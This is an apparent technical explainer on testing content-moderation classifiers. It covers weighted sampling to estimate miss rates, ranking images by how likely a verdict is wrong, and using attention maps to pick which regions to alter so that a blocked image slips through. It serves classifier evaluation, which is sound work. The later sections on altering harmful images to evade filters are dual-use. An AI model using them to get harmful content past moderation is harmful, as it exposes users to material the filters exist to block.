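The fraction (1/*N*)/*q*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the image's chance of being drawn under uniform sampling divided by its actual chance, so an image that the tester was ten times as likely to draw counts a tenth as much. For a classifier that always gives the same image the same verdict, the ideal would be to draw only failures, but the tester would have to know all of them already. Practical methods start with a guess at which images are likely to fail and improve it as the labels come in. *Active Testing* (2021) set out a general framework for choosing test inputs this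 way and correcting the resulting bias.

*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for estimating the F1 score of image classifiers for rare categories, which make up at most 0.1 percent of a collection. A classifier's raw scores are often poor guides to the real probability that an image belongs to a category, so the method starts with a batch of 10 labels and uses them to convert the scores into better probabilities. It then uses these probabilities to set each image's chance of selection. Each new batch is twice the size of the last, and the method readjusts the probabilities after every batch.

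In tests on three image models and 1,000 categories, with a pool of more than a million images, the method needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods to reach the same estimates. With as few as 100 labels, the variance of the F1 estimate was 0.005, which means a typical error of about 0.07. By comparison, a uniform sample of 50,000 images gave a typical error of about 0.055.

One of the competing methods labelled the images with the highest scores, as in the earlier all-suspect allocation, but with real classifiers. It did badly on the large pool because it never labelled the false negatives, and on a smaller pool of 50,000 images it consistently overestimated F1 when there were few labels.

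Kim and colleagues apply importance sampling to language models that almost never fail. They took templates for school maths problems and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Failures were concentrated in a few versions. On one template, 81 percent of the mistakes by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, occurred when a particular number in the problem was 35. They first sample names and numbers uniformly, then after each round make those that appeared in failures more likely to be drawn in the next. After ten rounds, they use the learned probabilities to estimate the failure rate.

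The researchers measured the gain by dividing the number of runs uniform sampling would need by the number their method needed for an equally narrow interval. Most gains were above 2. The largest was 156, on the template where the number 35 caused errors, using the majority vote of 16 answers to each problem. With 4 answers, the gain on that template was at most 1.27, because more of the mistakes were random and the sampler had less pattern to learn. On another template, where the same model failed more often and more evenly, the gain was close to 1 for any number of answers.

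These figures may also overstate the gain for a tester who uses the method once. Kim and colleagues report the gains from the best settings they tried, and they kept only results whose intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should. They checked this against a true rate they had computed separately, which a tester with a single sample would not have. A pool of user uploads also lacks a list of adjustable names and numbers, so a tester would have to find features of the images that predict failure.

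### Why some draws should stay uniform

Images with a very low predicted chance of failure get the largest weights, so a single failure among them can dominate the estimate. The usual protection is to draw a fixed share of the sample, *λ*, uniformly from the whole pool. Every image then has at least *λ* times its uniform chance of selection, so no weight can exceed 1/*λ*. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this cap to get guaranteed bounds on a control system's failure rate. Kim and colleagues set *λ* to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which caps the weights at 10, 3.3 and 2. The gains usually differed little between the three settings.

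In the running example, the tester could take 500 of the 1,000 draws from the suspect group and 500 from the whole pool. About 550 of the images drawn would be suspect. The tester would find about 35 misses, and the estimated failure rate would have a standard error of 0.30 points. No image would have a weight above 2.

### How weighted estimates go wrong

A tester who is keen to find failures might label 900 suspect images but only 100 others. Each of the 100 stands for 900 images. About 64 percent of the time, none of them is a miss, and the estimate is about 0.6 percent. The usual formula then gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.45 to 0.75 percent, which looks precise but excludes the true rate of 1 percent. If one of the 100 is a miss, the estimate jumps to about 1.5 percent. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because the many low estimates and the fewer high ones average out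 to the true rate. The rule of three is a useful check, because it shows that finding no misses in 100 images is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 percent in that group, or 2,700 misses.

Before settling on stratified sampling, Liu and colleagues tried two versions of importance sampling in which a weaker model set each question's chance of selection. Neither beat uniform sampling on their benchmarks. The weaker model was sometimes confident about questions that the stronger model found difficult, and the few such questions that entered the sample had weights large enough to dominate the estimate.

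In a simulation, Pinterest's measurement team found that concentrating the sample on risky items narrowed the interval around the estimate only up to a point. Dobi and colleagues raised the risk score to different powers, with higher powers concentrating the sample more on risky items. At a power of 1, the interval was about 46 percent narrower than when they ignored the score. A power of 2 narrowed it by about another 15 percent, but at a power of 4 it was 2.9 times as wide as at 1.

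A tester can check for this with the effective sample size, (Σ *w*)²/Σ *w*², where *w* is each item's weight. It equals the number of labels when all the weights are the same and falls as they become uneven. In the Pinterest simulation, it was 8 percent of the number of labels at a power of 2 and about 1 percent at a power of 4. When the team made the risk score less accurate, the interval became up to 63 percent wider but the effective sample size barely changed, so they also track the number of violations found.

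Weighting cannot correct for images that the sampler has no chance of drawing. Poms and colleagues save labels by sampling only the highest-scoring images at first and widening the range after each batch. They acknowledge that this can undercount false negatives but accept the bias because it reduces total error when labels are scarce. That is a poor choice for someone testing a moderation classifier for misses, because the harmful images with the lowest scores are the ones it is most confidently wrong about. Pinterest adds a small constant to every score so that each item keeps some chance of selection.

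Weighted results also need a different interval. Dietrich and colleagues note that binomial intervals, such as Wilson's, don't apply once failures have different weights. With many failures in the sample, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is usually good enough. Dietrich and colleagues derive a safer upper limit that holds for any sample size, but it is looser. In the half-and-half design with 1,000 labels, it would be about 3.5 percent, while the upper end of the Wilson interval for a uniform sample is 1.8 percent.

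Weights also magnify labelling mistakes. Under the optimal allocation, each labelled image outside the suspect group stands for about 126 images, so if a reviewer wrongly marks one correct verdict there as a miss, the estimate of about 1 percent rises by 0.13 percentage points. If only 100 images outside the suspect group were labelled, the same mistake would add 0.9 points. The failures with the largest weights are therefore the first to recheck. At Pinterest, when an alert flags a change in the measured rate, policy experts review the violations that influenced the rate most before anyone accepts the change as real.

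## Picking inputs the classifier is likely to get wrong

Software engineers use the term "test input prioritization" for ranking an unlabelled pool by how likely each verdict is to be wrong, then labelling from the top. The all-suspect allocation in the running example was a crude version with two ranks. A finer ranking should find more failures with the same number of labels if the tester has a good signal to rank by.

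### Ranking by the classifier's own scores

The easiest signal to get is the score the classifier already returns. If a classifier blocks images that score 0.5 or higher, an image that scores 0.52 is much closer to the threshold than one that scores 0.99. Mistakes tend to cluster near the threshold, so the tester can rank images by their distance from it, nearest first.

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, proposed a measure that also works for classifiers with more than two classes. If *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that the classifier gives to class *i*, then:

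DeepGini = 1 − Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub>²

This is the chance that two classes drawn at random with those probabilities would differ. For an image with probabilities of 0.5 for harmful and 0.5 for acceptable, the chance is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5, the highest possible with two classes. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it is 1 − 0.9801 − 0.0001, or about 0.02.

Entropy, −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, uses the same probabilities and also peaks when all the classes are equally likely. Two simpler measures are one minus the highest probability and the margin, which is the gap between the two highest probabilities. With only two classes, all of these measures rank the images in the same order, because each depends only on how far the probability is from 0.5. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, got identical results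 from all four when they ranked film reviews that a model had classified as positive or negative. Someone testing a safe-or-unsafe classifier can therefore use whichever is easiest to compute.

DeepGini ranks images badly if the tester applies it directly to a service that scores each harm separately, as OpenAI's does, because the formula assumes that the probabilities add up to 1. If an image scores 0.01 in all six categories, the formula gives 0.9994, so an image that looks harmless in every category goes to the top of the list. If one category scores 0.5 and the others 0.01, the formula gives only 0.75. The tester should treat each category as its own yes-or-no question and rank the image by the category whose score is closest to its threshold.

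### When the threshold is not 0.5

DeepGini and entropy rank inputs with scores near 0.5 highest, regardless of the platform's threshold. Suppose a platform blocks only images scoring 0.8 or above, so images scoring 0.78 and 0.5 both get through. If the scores are accurate probabilities, 78 of every 100 images scoring 0.78 are harmful, compared with 50 of every 100 scoring 0.5. The platform is therefore more likely to be wrong to allow the 0.78 image, yet DeepGini ranks it lower, at 0.34 compared with 0.5. Ranking images by how close their scores are to the operating threshold puts the 0.78 image first.

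Ranking images by distance from the threshold gives a blocked image with a score of 0.82 the same rank as an allowed image equally far below the threshold, although only 18 of every 100 blocked images with that score would be false alarms. A tester looking for misses under a high threshold should start just below it and work down through the allowed images.

The percentages in this example would not hold exactly for real scores. Weiss and Tonella note that a model's highest probability ranks inputs well but is an unreliable guide to the absolute chance of a mistake. Testers can use it to decide what to label first, but not to predict how many failures they will find.

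### Finding confident misses

A harmful image with a score of 0.01 has a DeepGini value of about 0.02, so it ranks at the bottom of the list among thousands of ordinary photos. Ranking by distance from the threshold also puts it there. A tester who labels only from the top will never see these confident misses. They matter a great deal in moderation because a platform can't catch them by lowering its threshold slightly.

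*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* raises the same objection to rankings based on closeness to the decision boundary, and combines them with a measure of how unusual each input is. One common measure is surprise adequacy, which compares the network's internal response to an input with its responses to the training data. In the distance-based version, the tester divides the distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class by the distance to the nearest example of any other class. A harmful picture in an unfamiliar style could rank high on this measure even if the classifier is confident about it, but one that closely resembles acceptable training images would still rank low.

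The classifier's predictions for similar images can also help identify likely mistakes. *MetaSel* (2025) combines the prediction for an input with the predictions for its nearest neighbours in the test set. An image with a score of 0.01 would stand out if several near-copies scored 0.9. Engineers who saved earlier versions of the model during training can also compare those versions' predictions. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) ranks inputs by how much the predictions change between versions, which requires no labels.

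Another option is to train a second model to predict the classifier's mistakes. It can learn from any feature of the input, including ones the classifier ignores, but it needs labelled examples of correct and incorrect verdicts. If those examples include few confident misses, the second model will probably fail to predict that kind of mistake.

### Measuring how early a ranking finds failures

Researchers usually compare rankings by the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. For *n* inputs with *k* failures, where *o*<sub>*i*</sub> is the position of the *i*-th failure in the list:

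APFD = 1 − (Σ *o*<sub>*i*</sub>)/(*kn*) + 1/(2*n*)

If a list of ten images has failures in positions 1 and 3, the APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. A random order averages 0.5. The best possible score is 0.9, because two failures can't both come first, and this maximum falls as failures become more common. Some researchers, including Feng and colleagues, rescale the result so that a perfect ranking always gets 1.

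When choosing a ranking, the number of failures found within the actual labelling budget is more useful than APFD, because APFD covers the whole list and a tester usually labels only a small part of it. In the running example, labelling the suspect images before the others gives an APFD of about 0.75. A ranking that puts 300 of the 1,000 misses among its first 1,000 images and scatters the other 700 at random has an APFD of only about 0.65. But a tester with 1,000 labels would find 300 misses with that ranking, compared with 60 by labelling the suspect images first.

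### DeepGini and the 2022 replication

Feng and colleagues tested DeepGini on models that recognised handwritten digits, clothing, common objects and house numbers. On 10,000 images of digits, it reached an APFD of 0.984, while the best ranking based on coverage (how much of the network's range of behaviour the inputs exercise) reached 0.658. When the researchers added nearly 40,000 adversarial images, altered slightly to fool the model, DeepGini's APFD rose to 0.991.

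Weiss and Tonella argue that adversarial images make DeepGini seem more effective than it is. An attack that makes the smallest change needed to produce a wrong answer typically stops as soon as the wrong class overtakes the right one. This leaves the two probabilities close together, a pattern to which DeepGini gives a high score. Weiss and Tonella instead used images they had corrupted with noise, blur and similar damage, and repeated every experiment 100 times with newly trained models.

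| Test images | DeepGini | One minus highest probability | Distance from training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, clean | 98.2% | 98.2% | 92.5% |
| Digits, with corrupted images added | 87.8% | 88.1% | 69.7% |
| Clothing, clean | 86.4% | 86.4% | 76.7% |
| Clothing, with corrupted images added | 72.4% | 72.3% | 71.5% |
| Common objects, clean | 70.9% | 70.8% | 61.2% |
| Common objects, with corrupted images added | 68.9% | 68.8% | 57.9% |

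The percentages are APFD values. DeepGini did worse on all three image sets when they included corrupted images. Its lead over distance from training data almost disappeared for clothing but grew for digits and common objects. DeepGini had no real advantage over ranking by one minus the highest probability in any row. DeepGini took about a second to rank the digits, compared with more than 17 minutes for distance from training data.

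The corrupted images are probably a better guide to moderation than the adversarial ones. A user who alters a picture to get it past a filter usually can't see the score, so they have no reason to stop altering it when the score is just below the threshold. The altered picture may end up with a confidently wrong score.

Weiss and Tonella also tested whether the chosen images were useful for retraining. Retraining on DeepGini's choices raised accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points more than retraining on the same number of random images, and the difference was below 0.2 points on clean test sets. Finding twice as many failures may therefore not double the improvement from retraining.

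### A learned ranking for video

Video gives a ranking more to work with, because frames change over time. Li, Dang and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing test cases for deep learning-based video classifiers*, built VRank, which trains a separate model to predict whether a video classifier will make a mistake. The model uses four groups of features:

- Temporal features describe how much neighbouring frames differ, along with simple statistics such as the mean and variance across frames.
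- Embedding features summarise what the video shows. An existing image model turns a fixed number of frames into lists of numbers, and VRank averages them.
- Prediction features are the probabilities that the classifier gives to each class.
- Uncertainty features are six measures calculated from those probabilities, including DeepGini and entropy.

To get training examples, the researchers ran each classifier on labelled videos and recorded which videos it got wrong. They tested VRank on 120 combinations of classifier and dataset, 15 with the original videos and 105 with videos they had altered, for example by flipping the picture or shifting the colours. On the original videos, VRank came first in all 15 cases, with an average APFD of 0.734, compared with 0.690 to 0.694 for DeepGini and similar measures and 0.501 for a random order. On the altered videos, its average was 0.692, again ahead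 of the other methods. The process took about three minutes per dataset, mostly to compute the features.

The gain over simple uncertainty measures is consistent but small, at about 6 percent on the original videos. The videos showed everyday actions, sports and road accidents, and each had one label for the whole clip. A prohibited image in a single frame is a different problem, because averaging the frames would dilute it. The labelled videos also came from the classifiers' own training sets. A classifier usually makes fewer mistakes on its training data than on new data, so a platform would do better to train the error predictor on verdicts its reviewers have corrected.

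### The 2026 replication on code models

Most tests of these methods used image classifiers, so in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) checked whether the results also held for language models for code. They used 17 models on three tasks: deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing (clone detection), spotting security flaws, and finding code that its developers had marked for later repair. They did not test moderation classifiers, images or video.

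They compared simple random sampling with 12 designs that use a signal to guide the choice of inputs, and tried each of the 12 with seven signals. All 12 choose inputs partly at random instead of just labeling the highest-ranked ones, so the tester can also weight the results to estimate the failure rate. DeepEST, which Guerriero and colleagues introduced in 2021, adjusts its choices based on the inputs already selected and draws some inputs uniformly at random. RHC sampling gives riskier inputs a higher chance of selection and never picks the same one twice. MCUCB divides the inputs into groups by risk and labels more inputs from groups with many observed failures or uncertain failure rates. KCenterHT spreads its groups across the range of the signal and samples at random within each.

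These are some of the results for clone detection with 200 labels:

| Design | Signal | Failures found | Typical error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | none | 40.61 | 2.5 |
| RHC sampling | margin | 91.52 | 11.1 |
| DeepEST | margin | 76.55 | 4.9 |
| MCUCB | distance from training data | 62.03 | 2.7 |
| KCenterHT | highest probability | 41.73 | 1.9 |

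Asgari and colleagues label the failure counts as medians, but they look like means. Based on the accuracies of the three clone-detection models, random sampling would find about 49, 2 and 69 failures, which have a mean of 40 and a median of 49.

The most accurate model, the one with about 2 failures, is the most relevant to moderation because it is wrong only 1 percent of the time. If the published spreads are standard deviations across the three models, as the random-sampling figures suggest, RHC sampling by margin found at least 80 failures with that model. RHC sampling by distance from training data had a higher average, 96.75, but its results varied so widely that it may have found only a few failures with that model.

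Guided sampling helped less where failures were common. The models for detecting security flaws were wrong on 31 to 54 percent of inputs, and random sampling found 77 failures in 200 labeled inputs. The best guided method, DeepEST with DeepGini as its signal, found 95.

The designs that found the most failures gave poor estimates of accuracy. In clone detection, RHC sampling by margin was typically off by 11 points, more than four times the error of random sampling. DeepEST's error was about twice that of random sampling, although in the 2021 paper its estimates were about as precise as those of existing methods. KCenterHT gave the best estimates but found hardly any more failures than random sampling. MCUCB with distance from training data was a decent compromise, finding about 50 percent more failures than random sampling with nearly the same error.

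### Evidence from moderation

Moderation teams use uncertainty to decide which items people should review. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared ways of choosing which items a toxicity classifier should pass to human moderators. Choosing the items with the most uncertain verdicts consistently gave better combined results for the classifier and moderators than the common practice of choosing those with the highest toxicity scores. This makes sense because a moderator who reviews the highest-scoring items will mostly confirm verdicts that were already right.

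That is good evidence for ranking by uncertainty in text moderation, but it doesn't show how many misses the method would find among images or videos. A tester can check this with any labelled moderation dataset, such as UnsafeBench. The tester hides the labels, ranks the images by uncertainty, and counts the failures among the first few hundred and among the same number chosen at random. A labelled sample of the platform's own uploads would be better.

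### Choosing a signal and dividing the labels

An outside tester can use only what the service returns. OpenAI's category scores are enough for ranking images by distance from a threshold. Amazon's default minimum confidence is 50 percent, so missed images may come back with no score, and the tester has to lower the minimum before ranking them. Google's five likelihood levels leave thousands of images tied, so the tester should start with the level just below the cut-off and draw at random within it. None of these services gives customers the internal responses needed for surprise adequacy, but a tester can still use a separate image model to find near-copies that received different verdicts.

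Engineers with full access to the classifier can choose from more measures, but the simple ones are a good place to start. In the code study, calculating uncertainty took less than a hundredth of a second per 1,000 inputs once the model had produced its scores. Running the model took most of the total time of roughly two and a half minutes.

The tester also has to decide when to stop labelling from the top. In *AdaStop*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose stopping when the estimated share of failures among the next inputs falls below the cost of a label divided by the value of finding a failure. If a label costs 50 cents and a failure is worth $10, the tester stops when the estimate falls below 5 percent. In their experiments, this rule found 65 to 84 percent of the failures with 9 to 31 percent of the labelling budget. In the running example, the tester would label the suspect images,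 where 6 percent are misses, and stop before the rest. That would leave 400 misses in the pool, so stopping doesn't mean the remaining images are safe.

Some labels should therefore go to uniform draws from the whole pool. The table shows how the split between uniform draws and suspect images affects a tester with 1,000 labels in the running example, where the true miss rate is 1 percent. The range is the 95 percent Wilson interval from the uniform draws alone, assuming they contain the expected number of misses.

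| Labels for uniform draws | Total misses found, on average | Range for the pool's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | none |
| 100 | 55 | 0.2 to 5.4% |
| 300 | 45 | 0.3 to 2.9% |
| 500 | 35 | 0.4 to 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 to 1.8% |

About 300 uniform draws is a reasonable share for a tester who mainly wants to find failures. Going from 100 to 300 nearly halves the upper end of the range, but the tester finds 10 fewer misses. Going from 300 to 500 loses another 10 and lowers the upper end by much less. A tester who has to decide whether a classifier is fit for release needs more uniform draws, and may need a larger total budget.

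The uniform draws also give the tester the best chance of finding a confident miss. After finding one, the tester can search the pool for similar images and label those next, even if their scores put them at the bottom of the list.

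## Using attention maps to decide what to change

Testers who alter images have to decide which part to change. Suppose a classifier correctly blocks a photo of a man threatening someone with a knife in a kitchen. Changing the knife's colour is more likely to affect the verdict than changing the tiles behind him. A tester who knew in advance which parts mattered could waste fewer queries on the rest.

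An attention map estimates which parts of an image most influenced the classifier's verdict. It gives each pixel or area a number, and software usually displays the numbers as a heatmap over the image.

### How the maps are made

The simplest kind of attention map is a gradient map, which shows how much the classifier's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, define each pixel's value as the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel, keeping the largest value among the colour channels.

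Gradient maps tend to be speckled. SmoothGrad makes several copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and averages the maps. Much of the speckle differs from copy to copy, so it cancels out.

Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline, often a completely black image, and changes it gradually into the real one. The value for pixel *j* is:

(*x*<sub>*j*</sub> − *b*<sub>*j*</sub>) × the average of ∂score/∂*x*<sub>*j*</sub> along the way

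Here *x*<sub>*j*</sub> is the pixel's value in the real image and *b*<sub>*j*</sub> is its value in the baseline. The attributions for all the pixels add up to the difference between the two images' scores. If the real image scores 0.95 and the black baseline scores 0.05, the attributions add up to 0.90.

Grad-CAM uses the inside of a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier. Each layer of the network produces grids of numbers called feature maps, which respond to patterns such as edges or, in later layers, parts of objects. Grad-CAM usually takes the last convolutional layer and adds up its feature maps, giving more weight to those that raise the score:

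map = ReLU( Σ α<sub>*k*</sub>*A*<sub>*k*</sub> )

*A*<sub>*k*</sub> is the *k*-th feature map, α<sub>*k*</sub> is the average gradient of the score with respect to it, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The resulting map is coarse because the software stretches the last layer's grid, which may have only 7 by 7 cells, over the whole picture.

An image transformer cuts the picture into patches, and each layer updates a patch by mixing in information from the others. The raw attention weights determine how much each patch contributes to the mix. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) selects image regions using the weights between the patches and a summary token, which collects information for classifying the whole image.

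Raw attention weights show where the model drew information from, but not whether the information raised or lowered the score. A patch with a large weight could be the reason the classifier labeled an image harmless. The weights are also the same for every harm category, whereas Grad-CAM can produce one map for violence and another for nudity.

### What access each map needs

| Method | What the tester needs | Computation per image |
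|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | The model itself, to calculate gradients | One run forward and one backward |
| SmoothGrad | The same | One such pair for each noisy copy |
| Integrated Gradients | The same | One such pair for each step from the baseline |
| Grad-CAM | The same, plus the feature maps of one layer | One run forward and one backward |
| Raw attention weights | A transformer's internal weights for the image | One run forward |
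| LIME, or hiding regions one at a time | Only the scores | One query for each altered copy |

LIME hides many combinations of regions and fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's score based on which regions are visible. Someone testing a commercial service without access to its internals has to use LIME or another method that needs only outputs. *Towards Targeted Obfuscation of Adversarial Unsafe Images* (Bethany, Seong and colleagues, 2023) used Microsoft's service, which gave only a true or false verdict. With such a service, hiding a region is informative only if it changes the verdict.

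### How XMutant uses the map

Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *XMutant*, describe a tool that uses attention maps to generate failures. They tested it on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, a model that recognises handwritten digits, and a driving system in a simulator. For a digit, the tool works like this:

1. Run the classifier on the image. If it names the wrong digit, save the image as a failure and stop.
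2. Convert the image into curves whose shape depends on a set of control points.
3. Compute an attention map for the current version of the image.
4. Give each control point a weight based on the map's values around it, then draw one point at random in proportion to the weights.
5. Move the point slightly, convert the curves back into an image and return to step 1.

The team drops any original that the classifier already gets wrong. Drawing points at random, instead of always taking the one with the highest weight, makes the resulting images more varied. The tool computes a new map in every round because the alterations accumulate and also change the map, so an old map could be misleading. When Kotyan and Vargas changed a few pixels in small photographs, the maps shifted towards those pixels or away from them. Slight changes across the whole image made the maps more diffuse.

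Chen and colleagues compared XMutant with DeepJanus, an existing tool that is equally likely to select any part. For digits, DeepJanus also moves the chosen point in a random direction, while some versions of XMutant move it towards the centre of the nearby high-valued area.

### A case with four regions

The choice of which region to alter can by itself affect how often a test succeeds. Suppose each blocked image has four regions, and that altering region A flips the verdict 20 percent of the time, while altering any other region flips it 2 percent of the time. If a tester chooses A with probability *w*, each try succeeds with probability 0.20*w* + 0.02(1 − *w*).

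| How the tester chooses | Chance of choosing A | Success per try | Success within 20 independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 25% | 6.5% | 74% |
| With a good map | 50% | 11% | 90% |
| With a misleading map | 5% | 2.9% | 44% |

A map can be fairly inaccurate and still help, because any map that gives A more than a quarter of the weight beats uniform choice. A misleading map is worse than no map. A tester who isn't sure whether the map is misleading can use it in half the tries and choose uniformly in the other half, which gives 8.75 percent with the good map and 4.7 percent with the misleading one.

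A tester using the good map succeeds about 1.7 times as often per try as one choosing at random. If computing the map makes each try take more than 1.7 times as much computation, the tester would do better to choose at random and make more tries. The map's advantage also shrinks as the number of tries grows, because a tester choosing at random will eventually alter A.

### XMutant's results

Chen and colleagues report in their abstract and introduction that, at half the number of rounds, XMutant found up to 208 percent more failures than DeepJanus for film reviews, 125 percent more for digits and 27 percent more for driving. The table gives the share of starting inputs that each tool turned into failures, using XMutant's best version for each task.

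| Task | Halfway: XMutant | Halfway: DeepJanus | At the end: XMutant | At the end: DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (100 rounds) | 64% | 21% | 76% | 32% |
| Digits (1,000 rounds) | 97% | 43% | 99% | 70% |
| Driving (40 rounds) | 95% | 75% | 95% | 95% |

By the end, XMutant's lead over DeepJanus had disappeared for driving and fallen to about 40 percent for digits. Two of XMutant's nine driving versions finished slightly below DeepJanus.

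The digit results are the closest to image moderation, and most of the gain came from using the map to set the direction of the change. When XMutant used the map only to choose which control point to move, and moved it in a random direction, it reached 76 to 82 percent after 1,000 rounds, depending on the version, compared with 70 percent for DeepJanus. When the map also set the direction, XMutant reached 92 to 99 percent. A likely reason is that repeated moves towards the same place add up, while random moves partly cancel out.

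A tester altering the colour or texture of a photograph may have no obvious equivalent of that direction, so the versions with random movement are more relevant to them. Choosing which part to change had a larger effect in the review test, where SmoothGrad guided only the choice of word and the failure rate still rose from 32 to 55 percent.

Computing the maps also takes time, and for digits it made each round 52 to 87 percent longer. The best version with random movement used Integrated Gradients and would have completed about 660 rounds in the time DeepJanus took for 1,000. By then it had produced failures from roughly 69 percent of the digits, so using the map gave no advantage over DeepJanus. The best version that also used the map to choose the direction of movement still did much better, producing failures from at least 96 percent of the digits in the same time.

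For reviews, rounds with Integrated Gradients took about 2.5 times as long, but XMutant still led 57 to 32 percent in equal time. LIME found as many failures per round as Integrated Gradients but made each round more than 200 times as long. In the driving test, the maps added less than 20 percent to the running time because the simulator took up most of it. Moderation may be similar if a person has to check every apparent failure, since checking would take far longer than computing the map.

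Some of the failures were not real. Ten people looked at a sample of the altered digits that the classifier had got wrong. They recognised about 90 percent of XMutant's images as digits, but only about 70 percent as the original digit. In the other 30 percent, the classifier may have been right to change its answer. Counting only the images that still looked like the original digit reduces XMutant's 99 percent to about 69 percent of the starting digits. DeepJanus did worse on both measures, and its results declined as the rounds went on, so its 70 percent falls to less than 49 percent. XMutant therefore keeps its lead, at least for the versions that used the map for direction, since the human check didn't cover the versions with random movement.

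A language model, GPT-4o mini, checked the reviews. It judged at least 89 percent of each tool's texts valid and more than 75 percent to have kept their original sentiment, with DeepJanus slightly ahead on sentiment. Adjusting for validity makes little difference to that comparison.

### Whether the maps are faithful

A map can look convincing and still be wrong about the model. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies every region with a substantial influence on the output and no others. It describes earlier research where some maps were insensitive to changes in the model's parameters, so they can't have revealed much about what the model had learned. In another experiment it cites, researchers removed the highest-ranked pixels from the images, retrained the models, and found that several explanation methods ranked pixels hardly better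 than chance.

The deletion test is a common way to check a map without retraining. The tester removes pixels in the order the map ranks them, highest first, and plots the classifier's score as they disappear. A smaller area under the curve means the score fell faster. Removing pixels in random order gives a baseline for comparison.

Two studies used this test with Grad-CAM on 200 images each and got opposite results. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), removing pixels in the map's order gave an area of 0.081, compared with 0.211 for random order, so the map found pixels that mattered. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), which classifies plant diseases, the areas were 0.356 and 0.340 for two versions of Grad-CAM and 0.225 for random order. The paper attributes this to signs of disease covering most of the leaf, so that removing one compact patch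 leaves plenty of evidence, while removing scattered pixels damages all of it.

Moderation images probably include both kinds. A weapon or an exposed body part is compact, like a hand making a sign, but a riot may fill the whole frame. A map that highlights one burning car in a riot could be a poor guide to what would change the classifier's decision. A tester should therefore run the deletion test separately for each category of harm. The result also depends on what replaces the removed pixels, because a black or white patch can itself affect the score.

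Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for reasonably flexible models, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, another popular method, can do no better than random guessing at showing how the output responds when a feature changes.

Suppose a model has one input, and its score is 0.9 at the input's current value and 0.1 at the baseline. Integrated Gradients gives the input an attribution of 0.8, however the score changes in between. The attribution therefore doesn't show whether a small change from the current value would raise the score, lower it or have no effect.

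The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but a map can still be useful for a particular classifier, as XMutant's results with Integrated Gradients suggest. Chen and colleagues argue that a search can tolerate imperfect maps because it only needs them to improve its odds of finding a failure. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly where possible. In the four-region case, a tester could alter each region several times and count how often the verdict changes. This takes many queries when there are hundreds of regions, but it measures what the tester wants to know and needs no access to the model's internals.

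### Evidence from moderation classifiers

Researchers have computed attention maps for moderation classifiers, mostly to hide or repair harmful areas of images. *Focus-N-Fix* (2025), for example, uses gradient maps from classifiers of sexualised and violent images to mark the areas that an image generator should correct.

Bethany and colleagues (2023) trained three classifiers and whited out the 20 percent of pixels that a map ranked highest. With Grad-CAM, this changed the verdict on 43 percent of the sexually explicit images, 79 percent of the cyberbullying images and 65 percent of the self-harm images. With Integrated Gradients, the figures were 32, 29 and 41 percent. They did not white out a random 20 percent for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the effect was due to the maps.

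*Image Safeguarding* (Bethany, Wherry and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, divided each image into regions and hid the highest-ranked ones until the verdict changed. The choice among five kinds of map made almost no difference. All five succeeded on 90.6 percent of the sexually explicit images and 72.8 percent of the self-harm images, and their success rates differed by only 2.5 points on cyberbullying. The method of dividing the image mattered far more, with success on the sexually explicit images ranging from 19.9 to 90.6 percent. This study didn't compare the maps with a random order either.

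Neither result is a rate of classifier failures, because the researchers were trying to hide the harmful content.

If a classifier misses a harmful image because it overlooks a small detail, its map may also be faint there. *VModA* (2025) gives two examples of harmful images that other moderation methods passed. One had a little blood on the head of a frightening character, and the other showed bullying at the edge of what looked like surveillance footage. A system that zoomed in on these areas flagged both images. An engineer investigating a known miss can ask a person to mark the harmful area and compare it with the map.

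As of October 2026, no published study appears to have compared choosing regions by attention map with choosing them uniformly at random on a moderation classifier. The case for using maps in moderation tests therefore rests on results from digits, film reviews and driving.

### What a moderation test would need

A useful comparison of choosing regions by attention map and choosing them at random would start with a random sample of images that the classifier correctly blocks. Both methods would divide the images into the same regions, apply the same alterations at the same strength, and use the same total compute, including what the maps require. Reviewers who didn't know which method had produced each altered image would check whether the ones that got through were still harmful.

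That check matters more when a map chooses the region than when the choice is uniform, because a map that works well will often highlight the harmful content itself. In the four-region case, suppose 80 percent of the flips in region A happen because the alteration removed the harm, while the flips elsewhere are all real failures. Altering A then produces a real failure only 4 percent of the time. The success rate falls from 11 to 3 percent for the good map and from 6.5 to 2.5 percent for uniform choice, so the map's advantage shrinks from 4.5 percentage points to 0.5.

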